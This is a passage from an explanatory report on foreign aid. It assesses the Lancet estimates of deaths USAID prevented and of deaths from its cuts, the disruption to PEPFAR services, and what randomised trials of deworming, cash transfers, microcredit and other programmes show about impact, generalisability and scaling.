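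Some good evidence supports the *Lancet* paper. Mortality fell most for HIV, malaria and neglected tropical diseases, all of which USAID worked on. Deaths from injuries, which the researchers used as a placebo test, had no significant relationship with funding. If the countries that got more aid had simply been improving in every way, deaths from injuries might well have fallen too.

The placebo test cannot rule out that health systems were improving for reasons other than aid, because a country can improve its clinics without improving its roads. *The Economist* made this objection in July 2026, in a column that the Hindustan Times republished. It pointed out that the poorest countries got the most aid and also had the largest falls in mortality, and that donors tend to favour countries with good health systems, which prevent deaths even without aid. The country constants remove differences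 between countries that never change, but a health ministry that improves over the period can still bias the estimate.

The model adjusts for such changes coarsely. It records only whether a country's income, number of doctors and so on are above or below the median, so a country that doubled its income without crossing the median is treated as if its income had not changed. The main model allows for changes over time by including indicators for a few periods of worldwide crisis. Child mortality roughly halved across these countries while USAID funding per person roughly doubled, so if the model does not fully capture the common trend, some of the fall in mortality could be wrongly attributed to aid. Cavalcanti and colleagues report that their results held up under other ways of handling time and in a separate difference-in-differences analysis.

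The main model also does not adjust for other donors' money. By its estimate, USAID prevented 25.5 million deaths from HIV by 2021. The US government's figure for all of PEPFAR is about 25 million lives saved by 2024, and USAID ran only part of PEPFAR. The *Lancet* figure probably includes lives that other American agencies, other donors and local governments helped to save.

Cavalcanti and colleagues describe their findings as strong support for a causal effect but not definitive evidence. That seems fair for the direction of the effect, but the evidence for the exact number is much weaker.

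### From an estimate to a forecast

The same paper contains the widely reported forecast of 14 million extra deaths by 2030. The researchers projected each country's income, schooling and other characteristics, then used their equation to predict deaths under two scenarios. In one, USAID funding stays at its 2023 level. In the other, it falls by 83% in 2025 and ends completely from 2026. The second scenario has 14.1 million more deaths over six years, or about 2.4 million a year, including 4.5 million among children under five. The uncertainty interval of 8.5 to 19.7 million reflects statistical uncertainty in the model. It does not account for the chance that the government makes smaller cuts or that a correlation in the model is not causal.

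The size of the cut has proved the least accurate assumption. The 83% figure was the share of programmes cancelled, which can differ widely from the share of money cut. *The Impact of the United States Foreign Aid Freeze* (Honermann, Grimsrud and colleagues, 2026) cites analyses of leaked lists in which officials had cancelled 71% of USAID's HIV awards by number, but only about 24% of planned PEPFAR funding by value. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, USAID's spending fell by 23% and its commitments to future spending by 43%, according to the Center for Global Development. That year included more than three months before the cancellations, so the fall over a full year could be larger. But Congress has since protected much of the health budget. *The Economist* puts global health funding for 2026 at $10 billion, $2.4 billion less than the year before.

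The forecast also assumes that aid will keep doing as much good as it did between 2001 and 2021. *The Economist* calls this fanciful. Child mortality in developing countries fell from 79 deaths per 1,000 births in 2000 to 42 in 2016, but only to 37 by 2022, which suggests that the easiest gains had already come. This is a good reason to expect less from additional aid, but a weaker reason to expect less harm from withdrawing existing aid. Much of the money was maintaining earlier gains, since HIV patients need their drugs every day and mosquito nets wear out. An abrupt stop can also do more damage than a planned reduction of the same size.

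The forecast also leaves out any money that others might provide to replace American aid. Nigeria's legislature added $200 million to its health budget, but American health aid there may have fallen by about $500 million. South Africa promised more money for HIV treatment. But most other rich countries cut their aid too.

Cavalcanti and colleagues present the forecast as a worst case, and Fortune (2025) reported at the time that they expected the number to fall quickly if funding recovered. The forecast assumes that USAID closes completely, which is not what the government has done with most health aid, so it is not a failed prediction.

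Other projections estimate different things, and people often quote yearly totals alongside cumulative ones. *Effects of reductions in US foreign assistance* (Stover, Sonneveldt and colleagues, 2025) modelled HIV, tuberculosis, family planning, and maternal and child health separately. Projections in *The Lancet Global Health* in 2026 covered mild and severe cuts to aid from all donors. The Center for Global Development multiplied the money cut by an estimate of lives saved per dollar.

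| Projection | What it assumes | Extra deaths | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cavalcanti and colleagues | USAID cut by 83%, then closed | 14.1 million | Cumulative, 2025–30 |
| Stover and colleagues | Deep cuts to US health aid in four areas | Up to 8 million | Cumulative, 2024–30 |
| *The Lancet Global Health*, 2026 | Mild or severe cuts by all donors | 9.4 or 22.6 million | Cumulative, to 2030 |
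| Center for Global Development | Actual fall in spending | 500,000 to 1 million | One year |
| Center for Global Development | Actual fall in new commitments | 670,000 to 1.6 million | One year |

The last two ranges are wide mainly because they depend on the baseline year. American spending on health aid was unusually high in 2024. Compared with that year, it fell by $3.1 billion in 2025, which implies about 900,000 deaths at $3,457 per life saved. Compared with 2023, it fell by only about $0.9 billion, which implies about 250,000. Cuts to humanitarian aid account for the rest of each total.

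Multiplying lost dollars by lives saved per dollar also assumes that those dollars were of average value. *The Economist* describes a case where this went wrong. Researchers at Boston University divided the $160 million cost of a USAID nutrition programme by $150, the price of treating one starving child, and concluded that about 1.1 million children would lose treatment and at least 168,000 would die. But most of the money went on preventing malnutrition, and the government moved the programme to another department instead of ending it.

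By 2026 the Center for Global Development had concluded that deaths in the 2025 fiscal year were probably much lower than its earlier forecast implied, except perhaps in humanitarian crises. One reason was that the government gave some priority to the most immediately life-saving aid.

### What happened to services

The best measurements so far come from PEPFAR's own clinics. Honermann and colleagues analysed records from 31,628 facilities and community sites, partly using a dataset that the government had released by accident. The reported number of people on HIV treatment fell from 19.0 million in the last quarter of 2024 to 15.5 million in the first quarter of 2025, mostly because some facilities, many of them in South Africa, sent in no data that quarter. Their patients may or may not have missed treatment. In facilities that reported every quarter, the number fell by about 2% and then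 recovered. These may have been the least disrupted facilities, so the true interruption was probably somewhere between the two drops.

By September 2025, 20.1 million people were on treatment, 1.3% fewer than a year earlier. Governments had moved staff to keep the drugs flowing, and half of the patients had received six months' supply at their last visit before the freeze. Other services fell much further:

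| PEPFAR service | Change, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|
| People on treatment | −1% |
| HIV tests | −18% |
| New diagnoses | −25% |
| People starting treatment | −24% |
| People starting preventive drugs | −33% |
| Frontline health workers | −24% |

These are comparisons over time without a control group, and some of the decline reflects missing reports, but diagnoses fell by 13% even in the facilities that reported throughout. Magaia de Abreu and colleagues (*Abstracts From AIDS 2026, the 26th International AIDS Conference*, 2026) compared the weeks when partners suspended their support in Maputo, Mozambique, with the same months of the previous two years, and also found a marked decline in HIV services. A person whose HIV goes undiagnosed is not counted as a lost patient and may not become seriously ill for years. Stable treatment numbers in 2025 therefore do not rule out many more deaths later.

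The US government emphasises the number of people on HIV treatment. According to Good Morning America, a State Department memo reported that as many people were on treatment in 2025 as in 2024 but left out the testing figures. Officials told reporters that the HIV programme was doing more with less, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration pushes back on claims that cuts to global HIV program*. The administration has also said that USAID misspent billions and achieved little, and has repeatedly insisted that nobody died because of the agency's closure.

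That last claim is very hard to defend. The Associated Press has linked deaths in Nepal, Myanmar, Nigeria and Somalia to the cuts (*What to know about USAID*, ABC News, 2026). In Malawi, a columnist for *The Economist* met the family of a 25-year-old woman who had died in labour after the cuts ended an ambulance service. Local health workers counted ten such deaths in under three months. Cases like these can show that some people died because of the cuts, but not how many.

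Most estimates of the number of deaths caused by the cuts come from models. *Impact of US government funding freezes on the HIV response* (Brazier, Duda and colleagues, 2026) cites modelling that puts deaths from the disruption to PEPFAR at more than 120,000 by November 2025. This may be too high, because treatment was disrupted less than many early models assumed.

### Losing the means of measurement

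The cuts could have been an unusually good natural experiment. Politicians in Washington chose the timing for their own reasons, so a sudden rise in deaths in Malawi could not have caused the cut in aid to Malawi. Researchers could compare countries and districts that had relied heavily on American money with those that had not. They would have to account for some of the largest cuts falling on places already in crisis, such as Yemen and Somalia. They would also need to know how many people died.

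Much of that information came from surveys and staff that USAID paid for. The PEPFAR and malaria evaluations both relied on the Demographic and Health Surveys. According to *Defunding Humanitarian Knowledge*, those surveys became inaccessible after the cuts, as did USAID's archive of six decades of programme documents. Many workers who recorded deaths also lost their jobs because of the cuts. The government did not publish official PEPFAR data for 2025 until April 2026, and the data covered only one quarter.

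Missing data can make hunger appear to fall. The World Food Programme's count of people short of food fell from 343 million in 2024 to 318 million in 2025, but the Center for Global Development quotes the agency as saying this was mainly because it had data from fewer countries. The center's *We Don't Know the Impact of Humanitarian Aid Cuts* calls for representative surveys in crisis zones, where the center's economists think the death toll may have been highest.

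Some of the lost data can be recovered. The household surveys ask about past births and deaths, so a survey in 2028 could still reconstruct much of what happened in 2025. But people forget, and interviewers cannot question families who have fled or died.

Outcome data may also affect which programmes survive cuts. The Center for Global Development's *Impact Data Helped Saved PEPFAR. What About Everything Else?* (2026) argues that good outcome data are a powerful tool for justifying aid. In July 2025 the Senate removed a $400 million cut to PEPFAR from a package that took back $9 billion of other spending, and Congress later kept global HIV funding close to $6 billion for 2026. New commitments for malaria rose by 44% in the 2025 fiscal year, while those for humanitarian aid, where the data are much poorer, fell by 62%.

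Politics could explain much of this too. WBHM's *PEPFAR escaped the rescission ax. But where does it stand?* attributes the Senate's decision to spare PEPFAR to the programme's long-standing support in both parties and to leaders' fear of a revolt over the whole package. Humanitarian awards are also short, so they lapse quickly when officials stop making new ones. Evidence of lives saved may have helped PEPFAR win that bipartisan support, but one programme's survival cannot show how much the evidence mattered.

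## What have randomised trials of aid projects found?

Since the 1990s, economists have run randomised trials of many kinds of aid project, including medicine for schoolchildren, cash, livestock, loans and village grants. In a trial, researchers create a comparison group in advance, whereas in most of the studies described so far they had to look for one after donors had decided where the money would go. The results vary widely, even among projects that looked equally promising when they started.

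### Deworming and spillovers

Intestinal worms infect about one in five people worldwide. They can cause anaemia and listlessness, and the pills that kill them cost less than a dollar per child per year. Miguel and Kremer (2004), in *Worms*, studied a Dutch charity's deworming programme in 75 primary schools in western Kenya, with more than 30,000 pupils. The charity could not afford to start everywhere at once, so it divided the schools into three groups of 25. Group 1 got pills and health lessons from 1998, Group 2 from 1999 and Group 3 from 2001.

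Most earlier trials had given pills to some pupils and placebos to others in the same school. But worms spread through soil and fresh water, so treating one child also protects that child's classmates. The share of pupils with moderate or heavy infections in early 1999 shows how much this matters. (The figures exclude girls of 13 and over, whom the programme mostly did not treat.)

| Pupils | Group 1 schools, treated in 1998 | Group 2 schools, not yet treated | Difference |
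|---|---|---|---|
| Took the pills when offered | 24% | 51% | 27 points |
| Did not take them | 34% | 55% | 21 points |

Within Group 1 schools, pupils who took the pills had an infection rate only 10 points lower than classmates who did not. Part of even that gap has nothing to do with the pills, because the same two kinds of pupil already differed by 4 points in the schools that were still waiting:

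34 − 24 = (27 − 21) + (55 − 51)

A trial that randomised pupils within each school would have removed the 4 points and found an effect of about 6 points. The infection rate fell by 27 points among treated pupils, but it fell by nearly as much among their untreated classmates. These figures are approximate because the pupils who missed the pills were not chosen at random.

The remedy is cluster randomisation, in which chance assigns whole groups, such as schools or villages, instead of individuals. Spillovers between classmates then count as part of the programme's effect. The price is lower statistical power, because pupils at one school tend to resemble each other. With 400 pupils per school and a correlation between schoolmates of 0.05, the sample has to be larger by a factor of

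1 + (400 − 1) × 0.05 ≈ 21

so 30,000 pupils provide about as much information as 1,400 unrelated ones.

Randomising by school does not prevent spillovers between schools. Siblings often attended different schools, and children from several schools bathed at the same places in Lake Victoria. If comparison schools benefit from having treated neighbours, a simple comparison understates the full effect by the size of that benefit. Miguel and Kremer found infection rates of 27% in the treated schools (Group 1) and 52% in the comparison schools (Group 2), a difference of 25 points. Some schools had, by chance, more treated pupils nearby than others, and they used this variation to estimate the benefit to comparison schools at 9 points. This made the full effect about 35 points after rounding.

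The researchers also sent staff on unannounced visits to see who was in class. Attendance was 9 percentage points higher in treated schools in the first year, and the researchers estimated that the programme cut absence by a quarter over both years. Test scores did not improve.

### The dispute over the deworming results

A decade later, epidemiologists in London repeated the original calculations and found errors. *Re-analysis of health and educational impacts of a school-based deworming programme* (Aiken, Davey and colleagues, 2015) reports that the most important error affected the estimated spillovers between schools three to six kilometres apart. Most other results changed little after correction, but there was no longer much evidence that attendance had risen in untreated schools. The 9-point estimate of S comes from the uncorrected analysis.

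In a companion paper, Davey, Aiken and colleagues (2015) analysed the trial using methods more common in medicine. The odds that a pupil was in school were 1.48 times as high with treatment in the first year and 1.23 times as high in the second. Only the second figure was statistically significant. Combining the years gave 1.82, with a very narrow confidence interval. A combined estimate would normally fall between the two yearly ones, so the researchers suspected bias. They concluded that the trial provided some evidence of better attendance, but with a high risk of bias.

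The original researchers replied that analysing the years separately discards useful information, because it ignores Group 2's move from comparison to treatment from one year to the next. In *The Case for Mass Treatment of Intestinal Helminths in Endemic Areas*, Hicks, Kremer and Miguel (2015) maintained that mass deworming is a cost-effective investment where worms are widespread. Infections in treated schools almost certainly fell. Attendance there probably rose too, but the estimated size of the rise depends on analytical choices that reasonable researchers disagree about.

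Other deworming trials have not settled the matter. *A positive consequence of the COVID-19 pandemic*, a review of the debate, reports that two rival meta-analyses now almost agree on how much weight children gain on average from mass treatment. One estimates 0.11 kg (95% interval −0.01 to 0.24) and the other 0.13 kg (0.03 to 0.24). The first interval just includes zero and the second just excludes it, so the two sides have described nearly identical findings as "no effect" and "an effect". Trials that treated only children with confirmed infections found large benefits, and over 90% of pupils in the Kenyan schools had worms.

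*Twenty-year economic impacts of deworming* (Hamory, Miguel and colleagues, 2021) followed a sample of the Kenyan pupils into their thirties and surveyed 84% of those still alive. Pupils in Groups 1 and 2 had been assigned an average of 2.4 more years of deworming than those in Group 3. Fifteen to twenty years later, the households of those in Groups 1 and 2 consumed 14% more per person, or $305 a year after adjusting for local prices, with a 95% interval from about −$7 to $617. Their individual earnings were 6.5% higher, but this difference was not statistically significant.

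Within those averages, consumption was 46% higher among people who had been over 12 when the programme started, and 8% lower (not significantly) among those who had been younger. The researchers had predicted that age would make little difference. They suggest the results differed because the older pupils gained more schooling, but unexpected differences between subgroups can also arise by chance.

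Even so, deworming may be a good bet. If the true gain were only a twentieth of the estimate, it would still be about $15 a year, and the pills cost a few dollars. A funder can reasonably pay for something this cheap without being confident that it works, as long as it has more than a tiny chance of working.

### Cash transfers in Kenya

GiveDirectly, a charity that sends money to poor people by mobile phone, gave about $1,000 each to more than 10,500 households in another part of western Kenya between 2014 and 2017. The payment equalled 75% of a typical recipient household's yearly spending. Egger, Haushofer and colleagues designed the trial from the start to measure spillovers, and reported the results in *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (2022). The trial covered 653 villages. The researchers first randomly assigned areas to be "high-saturation" or "low-saturation", then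 randomly chose two thirds of the villages in high-saturation areas and one third in low-saturation areas. Every household with a thatched roof in a chosen village got the money.

About a year and a half after the payments began, recipients and households that had received nothing were both spending 13% more than they would have without the programme. In dollars adjusted for local prices, the yearly gains were $339 for recipients and $335 for the other households, so comparing recipients with their neighbours could have shown almost no effect from the $1,000. Both percentage estimates are imprecise, with 95% intervals from about 4 or 5% to 22 or 23%.

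The neighbours gained mainly through higher wages, as recipients spent their money at local businesses. Prices rose by only 0.1% on average, possibly because many shops and mills had spare capacity. The average business outside farming saw about two customers an hour and could serve more without hiring anyone. Egger and colleagues estimate that each dollar of aid raised local economic activity by about $2.50. But the money came from abroad, so a government that taxed some Kenyans to pay others could not expect the same result. One of the researchers, Paul Niehaus, co-founded GiveDirectly.

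*Can Cash Transfers Save Lives?* (Walker, Shankar and colleagues, 2025) uses records of more than 100,000 births, collected in the same villages in 2023. Among poor households in comparison villages, about 40 of every 1,000 babies born during the transfer period died before their first birthday. The cash reduced this by 19.5 deaths per 1,000 births, or 48%. Deaths before the age of five fell by 45%. A simpler analysis, which used only the random assignment of villages and areas, gave reductions of 44% for deaths before the first birthday and 31% for deaths before the age of five.

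Infant deaths fell by about 40 per 1,000 when the payments overlapped with the month of birth, but hardly at all when the money arrived before the pregnancy. The effect disappeared after the programme ended. Recipients had 45% more hospital births, and women in late pregnancy or with a newborn worked 24 fewer hours a week. Deaths from birth complications and other causes around birth fell most, as would be expected if both changes helped.

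The main estimate is based on 6,347 births and, at these death rates, only around 200 infant deaths. That is far more than in an earlier trial of cash in Rwanda, where a reported 70% fall in child deaths was based on 13 deaths in one group and two in the other. The researchers in the Kenyan trial chose infant and child mortality as their main outcomes in advance, and the results remained significant after they adjusted for testing several outcomes. But they relied on families' memories of births and deaths.

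Untargeted cash is an expensive way to save lives. If about half of the 6,347 births were to recipients, the programme prevented roughly 60 infant deaths at a cost of $10.5 million, or about $170,000 each. Sending $1,000 only to women about to give birth might cut this to about $25,000. Walker and colleagues consider such targeting competitive with several health measures that the World Health Organization recommends. GiveDirectly acknowledges that its programmes will always cost more per life saved than those of the leading health charities. But these figures are the whole cost divided by the number of infant deaths prevented, and they leave out the value of the extra consumption.

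Cash can also serve as a benchmark for other projects. In *Cash versus Kind* (2021), Craig McIntosh and Andrew Zeitlin compared a child-nutrition programme in Rwanda with cash grants of about the same cost. They estimate that the cash would have cut households' debts by 73% and raised their productive assets by 30%. Neither option did much for children's growth within a year. Comparing a project with cash is a harder test than the usual comparison with no programme, because a project can do some good and still be worth less to a family than the money it cost.

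### Livestock and loans for the very poor

"Graduation" programmes try to lift the poorest families out of poverty for good with a package of support lasting about two years. A family gets an asset such as goats or cows, training, regular visits from a coach, a way to save, and some food or cash so it doesn't have to sell the animals. Abhijit Banerjee, Esther Duflo and colleagues (2015) ran trials of this package with 10,495 households in Ethiopia, Ghana, Honduras, India, Pakistan and Peru. Three years after families received the assets, and a year after the support ended, consumption per person was about 5% higher than in the comparison group. Income, assets and food security had also improved.

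A five per cent gain is modest for an intensive programme, so the programme's value depends on how long the gain lasts. Assuming that the third-year gains would continue indefinitely, the researchers estimated benefits at 1.3 to 4.3 times costs in five of the countries. Benefits were negative in Honduras, where many families had chosen chickens, most of which died of disease. A ten-year follow-up in India found that the gains grew for seven years and then persisted, which supports the researchers' optimistic assumption, at least for that site. A separate trial in Ghana found that neither the animals alone nor a savings account alone produced results similar to those of the full package.

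Microcredit is the practice of making small loans to people whom ordinary banks will not serve. The Bangladeshi microcredit lender Grameen Bank and its founder, Muhammad Yunus, won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2006, and supporters credited the loans with lifting borrowers out of poverty. In one of the first trials, Banerjee and colleagues worked with a lender that opened branches in a random half of 104 poor neighbourhoods in Hyderabad, India. After 15 to 18 months, some existing businesses had grown, but there was no detectable change in average household consumption, health, schooling or women's power within the household.

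Few households in this trial borrowed because of the programme, which diluted any effect on the neighbourhood average. In neighbourhoods with a new branch, 26.7% of households had a microloan, compared with 18.3% elsewhere, a difference of about one household in twelve. Even if those extra borrowers' consumption had risen by 12%, the neighbourhood average would have risen by only 1%, which a single trial could easily miss.

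Rachael Meager addressed this by pooling data from seven microcredit trials in a Bayesian hierarchical model. The model treats each trial's estimate as

estimate = true effect in that place + sampling error

and assumes that the true effects vary around a common average. An imprecise trial with an extreme result then moves towards the average, while a precise one stays closer to its own estimate. Meager (2019) concluded that the average effect on business profits and consumption was unlikely to be transformative and might be negligible.

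An average effect near zero could hide large gains for some borrowers and losses for others, so Meager (2022) estimated how loans changed the whole distribution of household profits. The effect was almost exactly zero from the 5th to the 75th percentile. Above that, it may have been large, especially among households that already ran a business, but those estimates are very uncertain. Loans may help a few people with good businesses to expand, which is useful but much less than supporters had promised.

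### Sierra Leone and pre-analysis plans

In community-driven development, donors give a village money and let residents decide how to spend it. Donors hope this will provide better wells and schools and make village politics more democratic. Katherine Casey, Rachel Glennerster and Edward Miguel (2012) tested such a programme in Sierra Leone after its civil war. Of 236 villages, 118 were randomly chosen to receive grants of $4,667, about $100 per household. Facilitators spent months encouraging those villages to include women and young people in decisions.

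After about four years, the programme villages had better public facilities and more market activity. On average, these physical and economic outcomes had improved by 0.30 standard deviations. Measures of how villages made decisions and worked together improved by only 0.03, and the study was precise enough to rule out an effect much above 0.07. Women and young men had no more say than before. As well as interviewing people, the researchers tested how villages behaved, for example by giving them a tarpaulin and checking how residents decided to use it.

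The trial is best known for its pre-analysis plan, a document in which researchers commit themselves to particular outcomes and tests before they see the results. They had 334 outcomes to analyse. With a 5% threshold for significance, a programme with no effect at all would still produce about

334 × 0.05 ≈ 17

A trial that measures many outcomes is likely to produce some "significant" results by chance. Casey and colleagues showed that they could have drawn opposite conclusions from their trial by selecting a few results. They could have reported that aid strengthened village institutions, because more villages took minutes at meetings and more women belonged to women's groups. They could also have reported that aid weakened those institutions, because residents were less likely to have used a tarpaulin they had been given or to have voted in local elections. Their analysis plan prevented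 this kind of selection by grouping the outcomes under 12 hypotheses in advance and requiring that each group be tested as a whole.

In a longer follow-up eleven years after the programme began, researchers found that the gains in public facilities and markets had lasted. They also found modest improvements in institutions.

Public plans also help readers judge the other trials, because readers can see what changed and decide whether the reasons are good. The 20-year deworming study had named consumption and individual earnings as its two main outcomes, and neither effect was statistically significant at the 5% level. Its abstract gives more prominence to a different outcome, a 13% rise in hourly earnings. In the infant-mortality study, the planned method for analysing the timing of payments implied that cash increased deaths at every stage of pregnancy. That contradicts the overall result,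 so following the plan exactly would have been a mistake. Walker and colleagues used another method and disclosed the change. They also changed how they calculated the main estimate, but filed that amendment before analysing the data.

### The Millennium Villages Project

The Millennium Villages Project took almost the opposite approach. The economist Jeffrey Sachs and colleagues launched it in 2005 to show that a large package of aid could lift African villages out of extreme poverty. It provided fertiliser, bed nets, clinics, schools and water to about half a million people in ten countries. The organisers chose the sites themselves rather than at random. They argued that measures such as bed nets had already been shown to work, and that it would be wrong to survey villages for comparison without helping them.

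Michael Clemens and Gabriel Demombynes (2011) objected that nobody would be able to tell what the package had achieved. The project had published before-and-after comparisons, but much of rural Africa was improving at the time. When Clemens and Demombynes compared the villages in Ghana, Kenya and Nigeria with the surrounding regions, the apparent effects were much smaller. They acknowledged that their own comparison was not rigorous either, since the sites might have differed from their surroundings from the start. For the next phase, they suggested finding pairs of similar sites and choosing one of each pair at random to receive the package, which would have added little to the cost.

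In 2012 the project's researchers reported in *The Lancet* that child mortality in the villages was falling by 7.8% a year, three times the 2.6% rate in rural areas of the host countries. But the 2.6% figure covered a longer and mostly earlier period, before child deaths began to fall quickly across much of Africa. Critics including Clemens and Demombynes showed that over a comparable period, mortality had fallen about as fast in the host countries as a whole. The paper's lead author admitted the error and withdrew the claim.

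In 2018, after the project had ended, Shira Mitchell, Andrew Gelman and colleagues, including Sachs, published a more careful evaluation. They compared the project villages with others that had looked similar before it began. The project villages did better on 30 of 40 outcomes, with especially large gains in farming and health, but the project met only a third of its goals and had no significant effect on poverty as measured by consumption. Because the researchers chose the comparison villages afterwards and had no baseline surveys of them, some of the difference could predate the project. A separate evaluation of a later site in northern Ghana collected baseline data and found better access to some services but no clear fall in consumption poverty.

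### Spending and effects

Total spending in the Millennium Villages, including contributions from governments and others, averaged about $120 per person a year, or $1,200 over the decade. For a family of five that is about $6,000, six times GiveDirectly's payment. GiveDirectly's cash detectably raised consumption among both recipients and their neighbours, but the villages project did not. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the villages project, which aimed mainly at health, farming and schooling and probably improved several of them. Still, a donor who judged the two programmes by their budgets or the breadth of their aims would have wrongly expected the villages project to raise living standards more.

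Good intentions don't predict results any better. The people behind microcredit and the village grants in Sierra Leone were as committed as those behind the graduation programme, and had equally plausible accounts of how their projects would help. But the loans did little for most households, and the grants paid for useful facilities but did little to change who held power.

These trials cannot show what share of all aid works, because researchers test projects whose managers agree to it, and usually ones that can be delivered in many separate places. That excludes work such as advising a finance ministry. The trials do show that some aid projects had large effects in the places studied and that many others had small ones, though the results may not hold in other countries.

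## Do results hold in other places and at larger scale?

A health ministry considering the Kenyan deworming trial needs to know whether attendance really rose in the trial's 75 schools, whether it would also rise in a district where few children have worms, and whether the gains would hold if the ministry treated every school in the country. Economists call the accuracy of an estimate in the setting where researchers made it "internal validity", and the extent to which a result holds in other settings "external validity". Randomisation helps a great deal with internal validity, but much less with external validity or with predicting what happens when a programme expands.

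### What a trial's average depends on

Deaton and Cartwright (2018), in *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials*, argue that a trial estimates the average effect for the people in it, who are often just those the researchers could reach. Applying the result to anyone else requires knowledge the trial does not supply. A treatment usually works only if certain other conditions, called "support factors", are present. For example, conditional cash transfers, which pay parents if their children attend school, need a nearby school and teachers who turn up.

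Suppose such payments raise attendance by 20 percentage points among children who live near a school and do nothing for those who live far away. In a district where 80% of children live near a school, a trial would find an average effect of 16 points (0.8 × 20). In a district where 25% do, an equally accurate trial would find 5 points. To predict the second result from the first, a researcher would need to know that distance mattered.

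Even a result that has been replicated may not hold in a new setting. Deaton and Cartwright borrow Bertrand Russell's example of a chicken that expects food whenever the farmer appears, because he has brought food every morning. On Christmas morning the farmer kills it. A randomised trial of the farmer's earlier visits would have supported the chicken's expectation without showing why farmers keep chickens.

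They apply this to a ranking by J-PAL, a research network that runs trials around the world. In the ranking, $100 bought 11.91 extra years of schooling through deworming in Kenya and 0.01 through conditional cash transfers in Mexico. The ranking could help a donor choose between those two projects, but it is little help in predicting which type of programme would do better in Ghana.

As Deaton and Cartwright accept, the argument applies to every kind of study, so it is not a reason to prefer weaker evidence from the same place. They also accept that some results hold in other places. Conditional cash transfers have raised school attendance in many countries, probably because most parents want money and many live near a working school.

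### How much results vary

Vivalt (2020), in *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?*, examined how well results generalise, using 15,024 estimates from 635 papers on 20 types of development programme. According to Collins's summary in *Generalisability*, for a typical pairing of programme and outcome, using one study to predict another gives the correct sign 61% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. A simple prediction of the effect's size is off by about 249%.

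Like Meager's model of the microcredit trials, Vivalt's method separates real differences between places from sampling error. It measures the real differences by their standard deviation, τ, which does not depend on the size of the trials.

Suppose 25 trials of a school programme find an average gain of 5 points in attendance, that τ (the standard deviation of true effects across places) is also 5 points, and that each trial has a standard error (its typical error from chance) of 2 points. The 95% confidence interval for the average effect is then about 3 to 7 points, so reviewers could be confident that the programme works on average. But the 95% range for the true effect in the next district is about −5 to +15 points, with roughly a one in six chance that the programme would reduce attendance there. If it has to add at least 4 points to justify its cost, it has only about a 58% chance of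 doing so. Another hundred trials elsewhere would barely change these odds.

A small trial in the district would help more. If its standard error were 5 points, equal to τ, the local result and the average from elsewhere would get about equal weight. A local estimate of −1 would then make the best guess +2, halfway between −1 and the average of 5 from elsewhere.

Programmes differ widely around this typical figure. In a 2019 presentation, Vivalt reported that the sign of the effect was predictable at least 90% of the time for bed nets on malaria, conditional cash transfers on enrolment, and text-message reminders on attendance. For most outcomes of microcredit and financial-literacy training, prediction was only slightly better than chance, partly because their average effects are close to zero, so even small differences between places can change the sign.

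Some of the variation also comes from grouping different programmes under one name, since two "microcredit" programmes may offer different loans. Vivalt found that study characteristics could explain part of the variation. But the method in the presentation was to use whichever characteristic fitted best, and there were only nine results for deworming's effect on children's weight. With so few results, at least one characteristic will usually fit well by chance.

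Programmes run by governments had smaller effects than those run by academics or charities, even after adjusting for sample size. But governments may choose different programmes or work in harder places, so the comparison does not show that government management caused the difference.

### Contract teachers in Kenya

Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues (2018) tested this directly in *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya* by having a charity and the government run the same reform, hiring contract teachers. Kenya's civil-service teachers have secure jobs and earned an average of $261 a month. Contract teachers cost much less, and a school can replace one who performs badly. Earlier trials in Kenya and India had found that contract teachers improved learning.

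The researchers randomly divided 192 government schools into three groups of 64. One group could hire a contract teacher through the charity World Vision, another could hire one through the Ministry of Education, and the third got no extra teacher. After 17 months, test scores in the charity's group were 0.18 standard deviations higher than in the third group, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th to about the 57th percentile. The gain in the government's group was 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero.

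These figures adjust for schools' scores before the reform. Without the adjustment, the gains were 0.15 and 0.12, and neither was statistically significant. Pupils in the government's group happened to start with higher scores, so similar final scores meant they had gained less. The adjustment is reasonable, because the researchers drew the groups by lot and found no sign of tampering. But the 95% interval for the gap of 0.16 runs from about −0.02 to 0.35, so the usual summary, "worked for the charity, failed for the government", overstates the evidence that the charity did better.

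Bold and colleagues looked for explanations in three places.

The ministry's teachers were somewhat better educated than the charity's. Two thirds of them were friends or relatives of existing teachers or school committee members, compared with 37% of the charity's. Neither difference was clearly related to pupils' progress.

The ministry paid its teachers three months late on average, and the charity paid its teachers two months late. Scores rose less where pay was later, and if late pay caused the difference, the extra month would account for about a third of the gap between the ministry's results and the charity's. Inspectors also visited fewer of the ministry's schools.

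In October 2010, while the trial was still running, the government hired 18,000 contract teachers nationwide. The teachers' union sued and went on strike, and the government eventually agreed to give all 18,000 permanent jobs. The agreement did not cover the teachers in the trial, but those working for the ministry may have expected it to, which would have weakened their incentive to perform well. About 38% of the ministry's teachers said the union represented their interests, compared with 15% of the charity's. The gap in test scores was about half as large where the ministry's teachers had no recorded contact with the union or the national programme.

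The political explanation matters most for expansion, because a union is unlikely to strike over 64 teachers. It is also less certain than the main result, because the study randomly assigned who ran the programme in each school but not which teachers met union officials. Schools where teachers met officials may have differed from the others in other ways.

The trial also varied pay, hiring and training for the school committees that supervised teachers. Under the ministry, the combination of high pay, central hiring and committee training produced the largest gain, 0.53 standard deviations. Only four schools tried it, so this is weak evidence that a government could make the reform work. The national programme left out the committee training, and the researchers had no data on how well its 18,000 teachers performed.

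### Published trials and government trials

A programme can also seem to lose its effect when it expands because the early estimates of that effect were too high. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) studied nudges, which are small changes, such as a reworded letter or a reminder, that encourage people to do something without forcing or paying them. It compared nudge trials in academic journals with all 126 trials run by two American "nudge units", teams that test such changes for government agencies. The nudge units' trials covered 23 million people, or about 180,000 each on average.

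| Trials | Average rise in take-up | Relative to the comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Academic journals | 8.7 points | 33.4% |
| Two government nudge units | 1.4 points | 8.0% |

DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the 7.3-point gap to selective publication, made worse by low statistical power. Journals are more likely to publish statistically significant results, and researchers may not submit the others.

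Suppose, for example, that a reminder raises take-up by 2 points. A small trial with a standard error of 4 points gets a significant positive result only if its estimate is about 7.8 points or more. About 7% of such trials would meet that threshold, and their average estimate would be nearly 10 points. If journals published only those trials, readers would see about five times the true effect, even if every researcher had reported honestly. Nearly all trials with a standard error of half a point would be significant, so their published average would be about 2 points.

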